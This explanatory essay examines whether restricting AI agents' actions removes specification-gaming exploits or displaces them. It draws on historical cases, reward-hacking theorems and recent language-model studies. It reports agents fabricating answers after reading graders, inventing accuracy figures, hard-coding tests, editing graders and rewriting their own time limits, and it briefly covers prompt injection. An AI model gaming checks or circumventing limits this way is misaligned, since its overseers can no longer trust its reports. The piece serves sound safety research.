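# Does restricting an AI agent's actions remove exploits or only move them elsewhere?

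## Specification gaming and the restrictions placed on agents

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by repeatedly taking actions and observing the results. Most current agents are built around a language model, which only produces text, so separate software called a harness connects it to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Developers tell an agent what they want through instructions, tests and scores, but agents sometimes satisfy the tests in ways nobody wanted. One common response is to restrict what the agent can do. That may remove the unwanted behaviour, or the agent may find another way to get the same score.

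### The agent loop and its score

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, follows. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies either with a final message or with a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code. Because the model never accesses files or the network directly, designers can have the harness refuse a call or have the operating system stop a program that the call has started.

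On a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), a grading program decides whether the agent did well. In reinforcement learning, a method used to train many current models, the grade becomes a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. A grading program can check only what someone has written a check for, such as whether the tests pass or a file has the right fields, but the designer wanted working software or a truthful report. The score is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal, and theorists call a proxy hackable if it can rise while the true goal suffers.

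OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example, which involves the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the race, and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players without needing to finish the course.

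In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the term its usual definition, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it simply flipped the red block over. They blame such results on the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which found a way to earn the reward as it was defined. They use "specification" broadly, to cover the agent's environment as well as its reward. In that sense, restricting the agent's actions changes part of the specification but leaves the reward as it was.

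Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 cases by 2020, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, have since published 26 more detailed accounts. The behaviour is also common in language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, counted an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scored highly on the evaluation. Every model they tested did this at a noticeable rate in most of the eight settings, which ranged from programming to customer service. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses the narrower term "reward hacking" for exploits that target the reward or the measuring mechanism.

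### Four restrictions

Designers restrict an agent's actions at several points in the loop. Constrained output limits the form of what the model can write. For instance, OpenAI lets developers supply a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a reply must have, that the model's replies then follow. A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may use and blocks all others.

A permission system decides whether to allow each tool call an agent makes. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, rules allow some calls, refuse others and refer the rest to a person. The harness enforces these rules, whereas instructions in the prompt affect only what the model tries to do. A sandbox works at a lower level. Anthropic's version uses the operating system to limit which files and network domains the agent's shell commands, and any programs they start, can reach.

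### Permitted and intended

The permitted set, *P*, is everything a restriction lets the agent do, and the intended set, *I*, is everything the designer would accept it doing. Their members are best thought of as whole sequences of actions. In CoastRunners, for example, the endless circling was objectionable even though each turn of the wheel was a normal move in a boat race.

The overlap between *P* and *I* is the intended work that the agent can do. Sequences in *I* but not in *P* are intended work that the restriction prevents. The remainder, *P* \ *I*, contains sequences that the software permits but the designer did not intend. Most of these are useless, but some gain the agent something, usually score, and these are exploits.

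In one setting built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the agent has a command line and a few task files, one of them empty, and must save an answer to each task in a results file. The prompt tells the agent that a program will loosely check that every task has an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. The agent was permitted to read files in the workspace and to write results, and no restriction on tools or file access would have prevented the fabrication without also blocking honest answers.

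A stricter format would not have helped much either. OpenAI warns developers that a model will always try to follow its schema, so it may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. Thaman observed a similar case in a machine-learning task where the checker required three accuracy figures and a saved model. The agent read the checker, wrote three plausible figures and saved an empty file in place of the model.

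If *P* and *I* were identical, an agent could exploit nothing without defeating the restriction, and no honest work would be lost. They are hard to match because *P* exists as code and *I* exists mostly in people's heads. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell a gaming solution from a welcome surprise. Their example of a surprise is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, explaining that players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and it helped to win the game. Restricting the program to accepted practice would have ruled out the move.

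Written rules can make *I* more explicit. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines a scope for its evaluations and counts it as cheating when a model goes outside that scope or does something the rules expressly prohibit. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly counts it as cheating when an agent solves a test task using information the task's designers did not intend it to have. But such a rule changes only what counts as acceptable. If the software still allows the prohibited action, the action stays in *P*, and an agent can break the rule without getting past any barrier.

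### What can follow from a restriction

Suppose a designer finds an exploit and shrinks *P* to exclude it. The designer hopes for removal, in which the total exploit rate falls by the full amount that the closed route contributed. In displacement, exploits through another route replace those that used the closed one. In a breach, the agent, or someone steering it, defeats the restriction itself and does what it was meant to rule out. In any of these cases, the restriction may also prevent honest work that needed the blocked action.

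Blocking one exploit could lead an agent to another, because a refused tool call does not end the run. The refusal goes back to the model as the result of the call, and according to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A different approach is often what the user wants, but it can also be another exploit, and the harness has no general way to distinguish the two.

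Some arithmetic keeps these results apart. Say that agents exploit in 10% of runs, a run being one attempt at one task, and that 6 of those 10 percentage points come from a single route, such as reading a file that contains the answers. The designer closes that route. If the closure holds, the exploit rates might come out in any of these ways:

| Percentage of all runs | Before | Removal | Half displaced | Fully displaced |
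|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed route | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All other routes | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The displaced share is (new total − 4) / 6, where 4 is the percentage points from exploits that never used the closed route and 6 is the points from those that did. A new total of 4% gives a share of 0, meaning the closure removed the exploits that used that route. A total of 7% gives one half, and 10% gives 1, meaning they were fully displaced. A total below 4% would suggest that the closure also discouraged other exploits, and a total above 10% would suggest that it provoked some. In a breach, the top row would not be zero, since some agents would still be accessing the file.

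The row for the closed route is the same in all three outcomes, and designers usually check that row. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes the convention that a repair to a benchmark task passes if the recorded exploit no longer works and a reference solution still does. The paper notes that replaying the exploit proves only that one recorded route is closed, and the protected information may still be accessible through another. Fresh runs are more informative. In one software task, an agent had copied the official fix from the project's version history. New runs passed legitimately after the repair, which is some evidence that the exploit was removed, at least for that task.

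Even with fresh runs, the sum is only as accurate as the count of exploits on the other routes. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A constant miss rate would distort a comparison little, but a detector tuned on the old exploit could overlook the new one, making displacement look like removal. Thaman checked by hand 50 runs that an automated classifier had passed as clean and found no missed exploits, but cautions that the classifier's rules may not catch new strategies from future models.

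The example also assumes that each exploiting run uses one route. If some runs used two, closing one route would leave those runs in the total even though no exploits had moved. The sample is also small. Thaman gave each model 40 separate task instances, besides the longer chains of tasks. With 40 instances, 4% is about two runs and 7% is about three, so the results for a single model could hardly show whether half the blocked exploits had moved elsewhere or none had.

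Exploit rates don't measure the legitimate work that a restriction prevents. An agent that can do nothing has an exploit rate of zero. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploitation separately, which also accounts for runs that reach the correct answer through an exploit. Restrictions do block legitimate work in practice. Anthropic notes that some tools are incompatible with its sandbox and offers a way to run them outside it.

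Restrictions that block honest work may also increase the exploit rate. In the data-entry setting with the empty file, the task was impossible to do properly. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models that they could skip a task they were unable to solve, invented answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The same kind of option worked less well in their programming settings, but the result suggests that agents game more when they see no honest way to finish. A restriction that blocks the honest route and leaves the agent no accepted way to report failure could then cause some of the gaming it was supposed to prevent. This is an inference, because the experiment tested only the effect of adding an honest option.

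### The gaming agent and the steered agent

In all these cases the agent exploited the task for its own score, and nobody was attacking it. Exploits can also come from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in data that the agent may read. NIST calls it agent hijacking when those instructions lead the agent to do something harmful that its user never asked for. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) puts adversarial attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, in a separate risk category from specification gaming by models that nobody has compromised.

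Evidence about restrictions often mixes specification gaming with attacks by outsiders, partly because the same restrictions are used against both. A sandbox that blocks a network connection does so whether the agent is gaming its score or following an attacker's instructions. But the two differ greatly in how exploits move once a route is closed. A gaming agent's next route depends on what its training has made likely and what it happens to find during the run, while an attacker can study the restriction beforehand, try many times and pick the weakest route still open. Results from closing the most common gaming route are therefore weak evidence of how an attacker would fare.

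The exploit rates also measure different things. For gaming, the rate is normally the share of ordinary runs in which the agent exploits the task. For prompt injection, it is normally the share of attacks that succeed, so a 4% rate in one experiment may not be comparable to a 4% rate in the other. The alternatives to restriction differ too. A better score, such as one that rewards the boat for progress around the course, removes the gaming agent's incentive to exploit the task but does not protect against an instruction hidden in an email.

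## What happened after designers closed a loophole

Researchers ran into specification gaming long before language models, mostly in simulated evolution and in reinforcement learning on games and robots. When an exploit spoiled an experiment, they usually changed the setup and reran it, and some later described what happened. Few counted exploits before and after the change, so their accounts can't be used to estimate what share of exploits moved elsewhere, but they do show how fixes hold or fail.

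Three collections contain many of the best-known cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about software that repeatedly copies its best-scoring candidates with random changes. Victoria Krakovna's public list, introduced in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merges several older lists and accepts submissions from readers. Dharna and colleagues extend the first collection to the rest of machine learning with 26 accounts, 16 of them new.

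Many entries describe an exploit and stop there. The cases below also record a restriction or a repair, and something of what followed.

### When the exploit came back

The most complete example comes from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for space. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand a high mutation rate, so he needed to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. The software therefore paused at every mutation, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

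Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, the test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test and replicated quickly outside it. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but rates still rose. An organism's code runs faster if it completes certain computing tasks, and some organisms now did those tasks only at random. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still speed up later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

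This was a breach rather than displacement, because the organisms kept doing what the veto was supposed to stop. Both failed versions judged an organism on a short sample of its behaviour in a separate environment, while the last version tracked the replication rate itself.

Peter Krcah's experiment with jumping creatures is closer to a case of an exploit moving elsewhere. Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. A typical creature was about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but evolution occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah changed the score to the height gained by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Evolution then produced a long pole with a heavy head that scored nearly ten times better without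 jumping. It kicked off, toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored arrangements with the physicists' energy model and put every atom at the same point in space. They patched the model to forbid that. The next run again got excellent scores, this time by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so it is unknown how many more patches the model needed.

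### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment is probably the best-known example of exploits that kept appearing, though it is not a clear-cut one. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite reward.

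Early versions of the playground had no edge. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders picked up a piece of wall and ran backwards forever behind it, so they always won. According to a 2019 summary of the project by the technology news site Packt Hub, hiders learned to do this only in rare cases. The designers responded to the running by enclosing the play area with walls and adding a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

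The teams then developed the kind of play Baker and colleagues wanted. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million episodes of training, seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the box moved with the seeker on top. Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

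Only the ramp trick looks much like displacement. The designers had closed a route that the hiders used, but box surfing was an exploit by the seekers, who were responding to the locked ramps rather than to the new boundary. The hiders used the ramp trick for the same purpose as running away, and it used the boundary meant to contain them. Even so, the boundary may have uncovered these exploits more than it caused them. If hiders can win every game by running, neither team gains much from learning what ramps and boxes can do.

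### Restrictions that blocked the ordinary route

In some cases, designers removed the usual means of doing the task rather than closing a loophole, and the search found a substitute they had not considered.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a board of reconfigurable switches. They left out capacitors, the components that normally set the timing, to force an unusual design. Circuits earned points for producing any measurable signal, a frequency of 25 kHz and a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It had become a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period for the circuit to score well.

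The lack of capacitors probably contributed to the exploit by making a real oscillator much harder to build. But the score also gave credit for amplified noise, and *AI Finds A Way* reports no comparison run with capacitors and no fix for the exploit.

Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm whose gripper had been disabled so that it could not open or close. The experimenters expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily, but the search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the fingers apart and lodged between them. The arm could then carry the box almost anywhere. The restriction disabled the gripper's motor, but the box could still push the fingers open.

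A limit on computing time failed for a related reason. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty programs, ran under a cap on processor use meant to prevent runaway computation. It produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. The cap did not limit how long someone had to wait for a program to finish.

The AI Scientist, a language-model system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each one. After one experiment hit the limit, the system tried to extend it by rewriting the code instead of making the experiment faster. The designers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch.

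### Repairs that reportedly worked

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent got stuck in the starting town beside animated water and flowers, because the animation kept producing slightly different screens and each one earned a reward. After Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, the animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

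OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, with rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. The judges saw the scene from one camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and reported that this solved the problem. The fix improved what the judges could see without restricting the hand's movements or changing the aim of the task.

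The most direct example of an action restriction comes from nuclear fusion. Researchers used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. After the researchers removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, it controlled the plasma without the strain.

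Closing loopholes also worked in older simulations. Karl Sims's virtual swimmers twitched small body parts to exploit errors in the physics calculation, and his jumpers knocked their own parts together to trigger a collision bug that threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched the bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. In the video game NERO, robots learned to wiggle up walls, but after the developers fixed the fault, they walked around the walls instead.

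### The order of the two StarCraft exploits

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) tests cooperation in small StarCraft II battles, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In some experiments, the agents left the area where they had control. The game's built-in opponent software, a fairly good player, then took over their units, and the agents' rewards went up. The designers changed the boundary logic so that this software could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues mention no later exploit of the boundary.

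The agents had a second exploit. They earned reward for damaging enemies' health or shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents repeatedly shot them down and let them recover. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents went on to break the simulator after this exploit was patched, which would make the boundary trick a case of displacement.

Jakob Foerster's first-hand account does not clearly support that order. He places the boundary trick in "the first experiments" without reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate steps such as damage). The shield exploit depended on those extra rewards. Foerster may mean the first experiments of all, in which case the boundary trick came before the shield exploit and cannot have replaced it. Or he may mean the first ones after the team dropped the damage reward, which would fit the published order. Because the order is uncertain, the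 StarCraft case includes two exploits and one documented repair, but it should not count as displacement.

| Case | Restriction or repair | What happened next | What finally worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital organisms | Delete mutants that replicate faster in a test | Organisms stopped replicating in the test, then varied their behaviour at random | Tracking replication along each lineage |
| Jumping creatures | Score the lowest block, not the centre of gravity | Poles toppled and swung their feet up | Nothing reported |
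| Carbon atoms | Forbid atoms from sharing a position | The search broke another physical law | Nothing; the project ended |
| Hide-and-seek | Walls and a penalty for leaving | Seekers surfed on boxes; hiders pushed ramps through the wall | The boundary stopped the running; nothing reported for the rest |
| Evolved oscillator | No capacitors | A circuit picked up radio signals | Nothing reported |
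| Pokémon | Higher novelty threshold | The agent explored the map | The same repair |
| Robot hand | Depth cues for the judges | No further trick reported | The same repair |
| StarCraft boundary | Built-in software can no longer take over | No further boundary exploit reported | The same repair |
| Tokamak | Some coils removed from the controls | Retraining succeeded without the strain | The same repair |

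### Changing the objective or changing the environment

Dharna and colleagues divide these failures by the repair they call for. If the score rewards the wrong thing, designers generally have to revise it. If the score is reasonable but the environment lets an agent skip the challenge, they have to fix a bug or enforce an unstated rule. Dharna and colleagues admit that the line is blurred. They say they would have classed the StarCraft behaviour under faulty rewards if the designers had penalised agents for leaving the area. The hide-and-seek designers made both kinds of repair.

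Neither kind of repair clearly did better in these cases. Changing the score worked for the Pokémon agent but failed for the jumping creatures, while patching the simulator worked for Sims's swimmers but failed for the carbon atoms. The outcome seems to depend more on which behaviour is the easiest way to score after the repair. Once the flowers no longer earned the Pokémon agent a reward, the easiest way left to find unfamiliar screens was to walk somewhere new, which was what Whidden wanted. Among the jumping creatures, a falling pole was still easier to evolve than a powerful jump after towers stopped scoring well.

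This is an inference from a handful of stories, but an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici gives it some support. They evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of the robots got there by spinning instead of steering as a textbook design would. They found that a very large part of the space of possible controllers produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. Spinning was legitimate in that task, but an exploit that is just as easy to find would presumably have the same advantage over a legitimate solution.

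Removing an action guarantees that the agent cannot use it, while a penalty only makes it less attractive. The tokamak controller could not use the coils once they were removed from its controls, however much reward they would have brought. In hide-and-seek, the penalty was 10 points and hiders could earn only one point at each step, but the designers still added walls.

A rule in the environment gives that stronger guarantee, but it also blocks legitimate uses of whatever it removes. To stop tiny simulated robots from exploiting a physics error to vibrate across the ground, one team raised the minimum body size, among other changes. This excluded all smaller bodies, including any that might have moved legitimately. Sumeet Batra and colleagues lifted a common rule in simulated walking, which ends a run if the robot's torso drops too low. Without the rule, their humanoid fell over and learned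 to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Batra's team welcomed this because they were looking for varied gaits, but a designer who wanted a walking robot would have wanted to keep the rule.

Neither kind of repair is guaranteed to work on the next agent. Researchers had long used a task in NetHack, a dungeon game, in which the agent must find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded in 40% of attempts, far better than earlier ones. It stayed on the first level, ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until a nearby creature looked like the Oracle, which the reward check accepted. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. A repair that has held for years may likewise have held only because the agents tested were worse at finding exploits.

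### Why these stories give no rate

About half of the cases in the table ended with the exploit gone. That fraction is almost no evidence of how often repairs work, because of how the cases were collected. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection. The call for *AI Finds A Way* was for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. Krakovna's list includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack. According to a follow-up note to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a number of new submissions came in after the list attracted attention, so the supply of cases depends partly on publicity.

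People rarely write up a repair that simply worked, so published cases can overstate how often closing a loophole leads to a new exploit. Suppose that designers make 1,000 repairs and that a new exploit follows 50 of them. If researchers write up one in five of those 50 and one in a hundred of the other 950, readers will find about 10 cases of each kind. New exploits would appear to follow half of all repairs, when the true figure is 5%. These reporting rates are invented, and no one knows the real ones. The size of the distortion depends on how far apart the two rates are. If researchers were only twice as likely to write up a repair that led to a new exploit, the apparent share would be about 10%.

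Some of the missing evidence would instead show patches failing. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally present the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one, so a patch that failed along the way usually goes unreported. Reports of success can also give little evidence. For the robot hand, the evidence is one sentence from the team that made the repair, with no count of how often the hand only appeared to grasp the object afterwards.

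The three collections also don't independently confirm one another. Lehman, Krakovna and Jeff Clune all co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, which repeats the story of Ofria's organisms from the earlier paper. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. That would help estimate the frequency of surprises, but calculating a displacement rate requires a record of every repair, including the dull ones, and a count of exploits in new runs after each repair.

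## What theory says about a smaller set of allowed behaviours

In the cases above, a repair seemed to work when the easiest remaining way to score was something the designer wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether an agent could ever raise its score while making the true result worse. The answer depends on which behaviours the agent can choose from, so their theorems are directly relevant to restricting its actions.

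### Hackable and unhackable proxies

The theorems concern policies, which give the probability of each action in every state of the environment. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic if some of its choices are random. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let V(π) be the value of policy π under the true reward, meaning what the designer wants, and S(π) its value under the proxy.

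The proxy and the true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

V(π) > V(π′) and S(π) < S(π′).

The true reward and the proxy are unhackable if the set contains no pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count as an opposite ranking. A trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, is therefore unhackable, and so is an equivalent proxy, which ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

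Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If it gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

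### Two theorems

That safety depends on the robot never acting at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. On average, this earns half a point from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns a full point but is worth 1, so the proxy gives a higher score to the option that is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is hackable. The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state, but it assumes nothing else about how the environment works.

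The proof represents each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. This sum is linear, so policies of equal true value lie on a flat surface, as do policies with equal proxy scores. In two dimensions, the surfaces through a given policy are straight lines. If the lines cross there, they leave a wedge in which the true value is higher and the proxy score lower than at the crossing. When the agent can use every policy in a small disc around the crossing, some of those policies fall in the wedge. If the lines don't cross, they coincide, and the two rewards rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

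Removing bad policies doesn't help, because the argument needs only a small continuous region of policies. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Whatever the true reward, at least one proxy is unhackable, nontrivial and not equivalent to it. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every ranking. Because there are finitely many policies, some pair must be the first to change order, and it must tie before it reverses. The reward at that tie gives equal value to at least one pair that the true reward distinguishes, and it doesn't contradict the true reward's ranking of any pair.

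*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this proof by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they did, the first tie would make all the policies tie and leave a trivial proxy. Two points always lie on a line, so the guarantee never applies to a set of just two policies.

The finite-set theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists for the smaller set, but the designer's current proxy may not be safe. The proof doesn't help the designer find a safe one, because it starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have in usable form.

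Removing tools doesn't leave a finite set of policies either. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes the usual method in reinforcement learning, a mask that sets the probability of each removed action to zero. The agent can still randomise among the remaining actions, and even two actions allow infinitely many stochastic policies. The discouraging theorem therefore still applies, but to a smaller environment. A restriction can, however, remove the policies on which the existing proxy and the true reward disagree.

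### Four policies

Suppose a programming agent can choose among four policies, each with an invented true value and proxy score. Full honest work has a true value of 10 and a proxy score of 8, while partial honest work has 6 for both. Hard-coding the answers to the visible tests has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 9, and editing the grader has a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 10. The agent picks the available policy with the highest proxy score.

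| What the designer forbids | What the agent does | Proxy score | True value | Pairs ranked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edits the grader | 10 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Hard-coding only | Edits the grader | 10 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Editing the grader | Hard-codes the tests | 9 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Both exploits | Full honest work | 8 | 10 | 0 of 1 |
| Editing the grader, and a tool that full work needs | Hard-codes the tests | 9 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

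If the designer forbids only editing the grader, the agent switches to hard-coding, and the displaced share defined earlier is 1. If the designer also forbids hard-coding, the agent does the full work and the share is 0. The ban on editing the grader works equally well in both cases, but the allowed behaviour that ranks highest on the proxy is hard-coding in the first case and the full work in the second.

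The result is good because the existing proxy happens to rank full work above partial work, as the true reward does. Randomly mixing the two policies would not change this, because the proxy and true values both rise steadily with the share of full work. The finite-set theorem doesn't explain the result, since only two policies remain and the theorem doesn't cover sets of two.

The proxy score falls from 10 to 9 to 8 as the true value rises from 0 to 1 to 10. A designer who saw only the score would conclude that each restriction made the agent worse.

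In the last row, the designer has also blocked a tool that full work needs. The agent behaves exactly as it did when only the grader edit was forbidden, so losing the tool has no visible effect. If the designer also blocked hard-coding, the best remaining policy would be partial work, worth 6 instead of 10.

This kind of restriction can even turn an honest agent into one that cheats. If hard-coding scores 7 instead of 9 and the grader is already out of reach, the agent does the full work, which scores 8. If the tool is then removed, the agent's best option is hard-coding, which scores 7, while partial work scores 6. Removing policies can never create a new reversed pair, but it can remove the honest policy that scored highest and leave an exploit in its place.

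The same variation shows why a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Before the tool disappears, the proxy ranks hard-coding above partial work, which is a reversed pair, but the agent picks neither. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversed pair, including those that no agent would encounter while optimising the proxy.

Training experiments have produced similar shifts. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses. Its score on that program rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. When the researchers blocked some of the weaknesses, the model turned to those that still earned reward. Rewarding it on the complete tests suppressed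 the hacking, but the hacking soon returned when the researchers restored the incomplete tests.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) is closer to the case of the missing tool. It studied two small language models that could return to hacking after solving problems legitimately for a while. With easier problems, one of them never returned to hacking. The researchers then capped how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, lowering the cap in steps from 50 to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner as the cap was lowered. The cap reduced the reward for honest work, whereas a missing tool removes the means of doing it, but in the example both changes push honest work down the proxy's ranking.

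### Finer actions and more capable agents

The theorems don't predict how often agents will find the reversed pairs. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test in four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly, at a threshold of network size.

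In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp and left the passengers there stuck. Stopping the car raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join.

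One of their tests was close to a restriction on actions. In the traffic environment, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then varied the step while keeping the network the same size. Coarser steps left the proxy reward roughly constant and raised the true reward. This is mild support for restriction, from one simulator. Rounding also makes every manoeuvre less precise, whether or not it exploits the proxy, so the test is weak evidence about blocking one particular exploit.

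*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reproduced the basic finding in three of the environments, with health and cost swapping roles in the insulin task. It compared each trained agent with an ordinary base policy, such as a model of human driving. On the true reward, where higher is better, the agent trained on the proxy alone scored −57,380 in the traffic task, against −2,280 for the base policy. The scores were −29.57 against −12.26 in the pandemic task and −599,000 against −72,600 in the insulin task.

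The claim that more capable agents hack more has held up less well. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. Even the strongest had some gap, and extra rounds of revision didn't reliably close it. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found no significant trend in hacking over time across all models, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

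Some of this difference may come from the measurements. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but a weak model could write each feature without reward hacking and still fail to make them work together. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) raises a similar problem with planted bugs, which a less capable model may trigger by accident.

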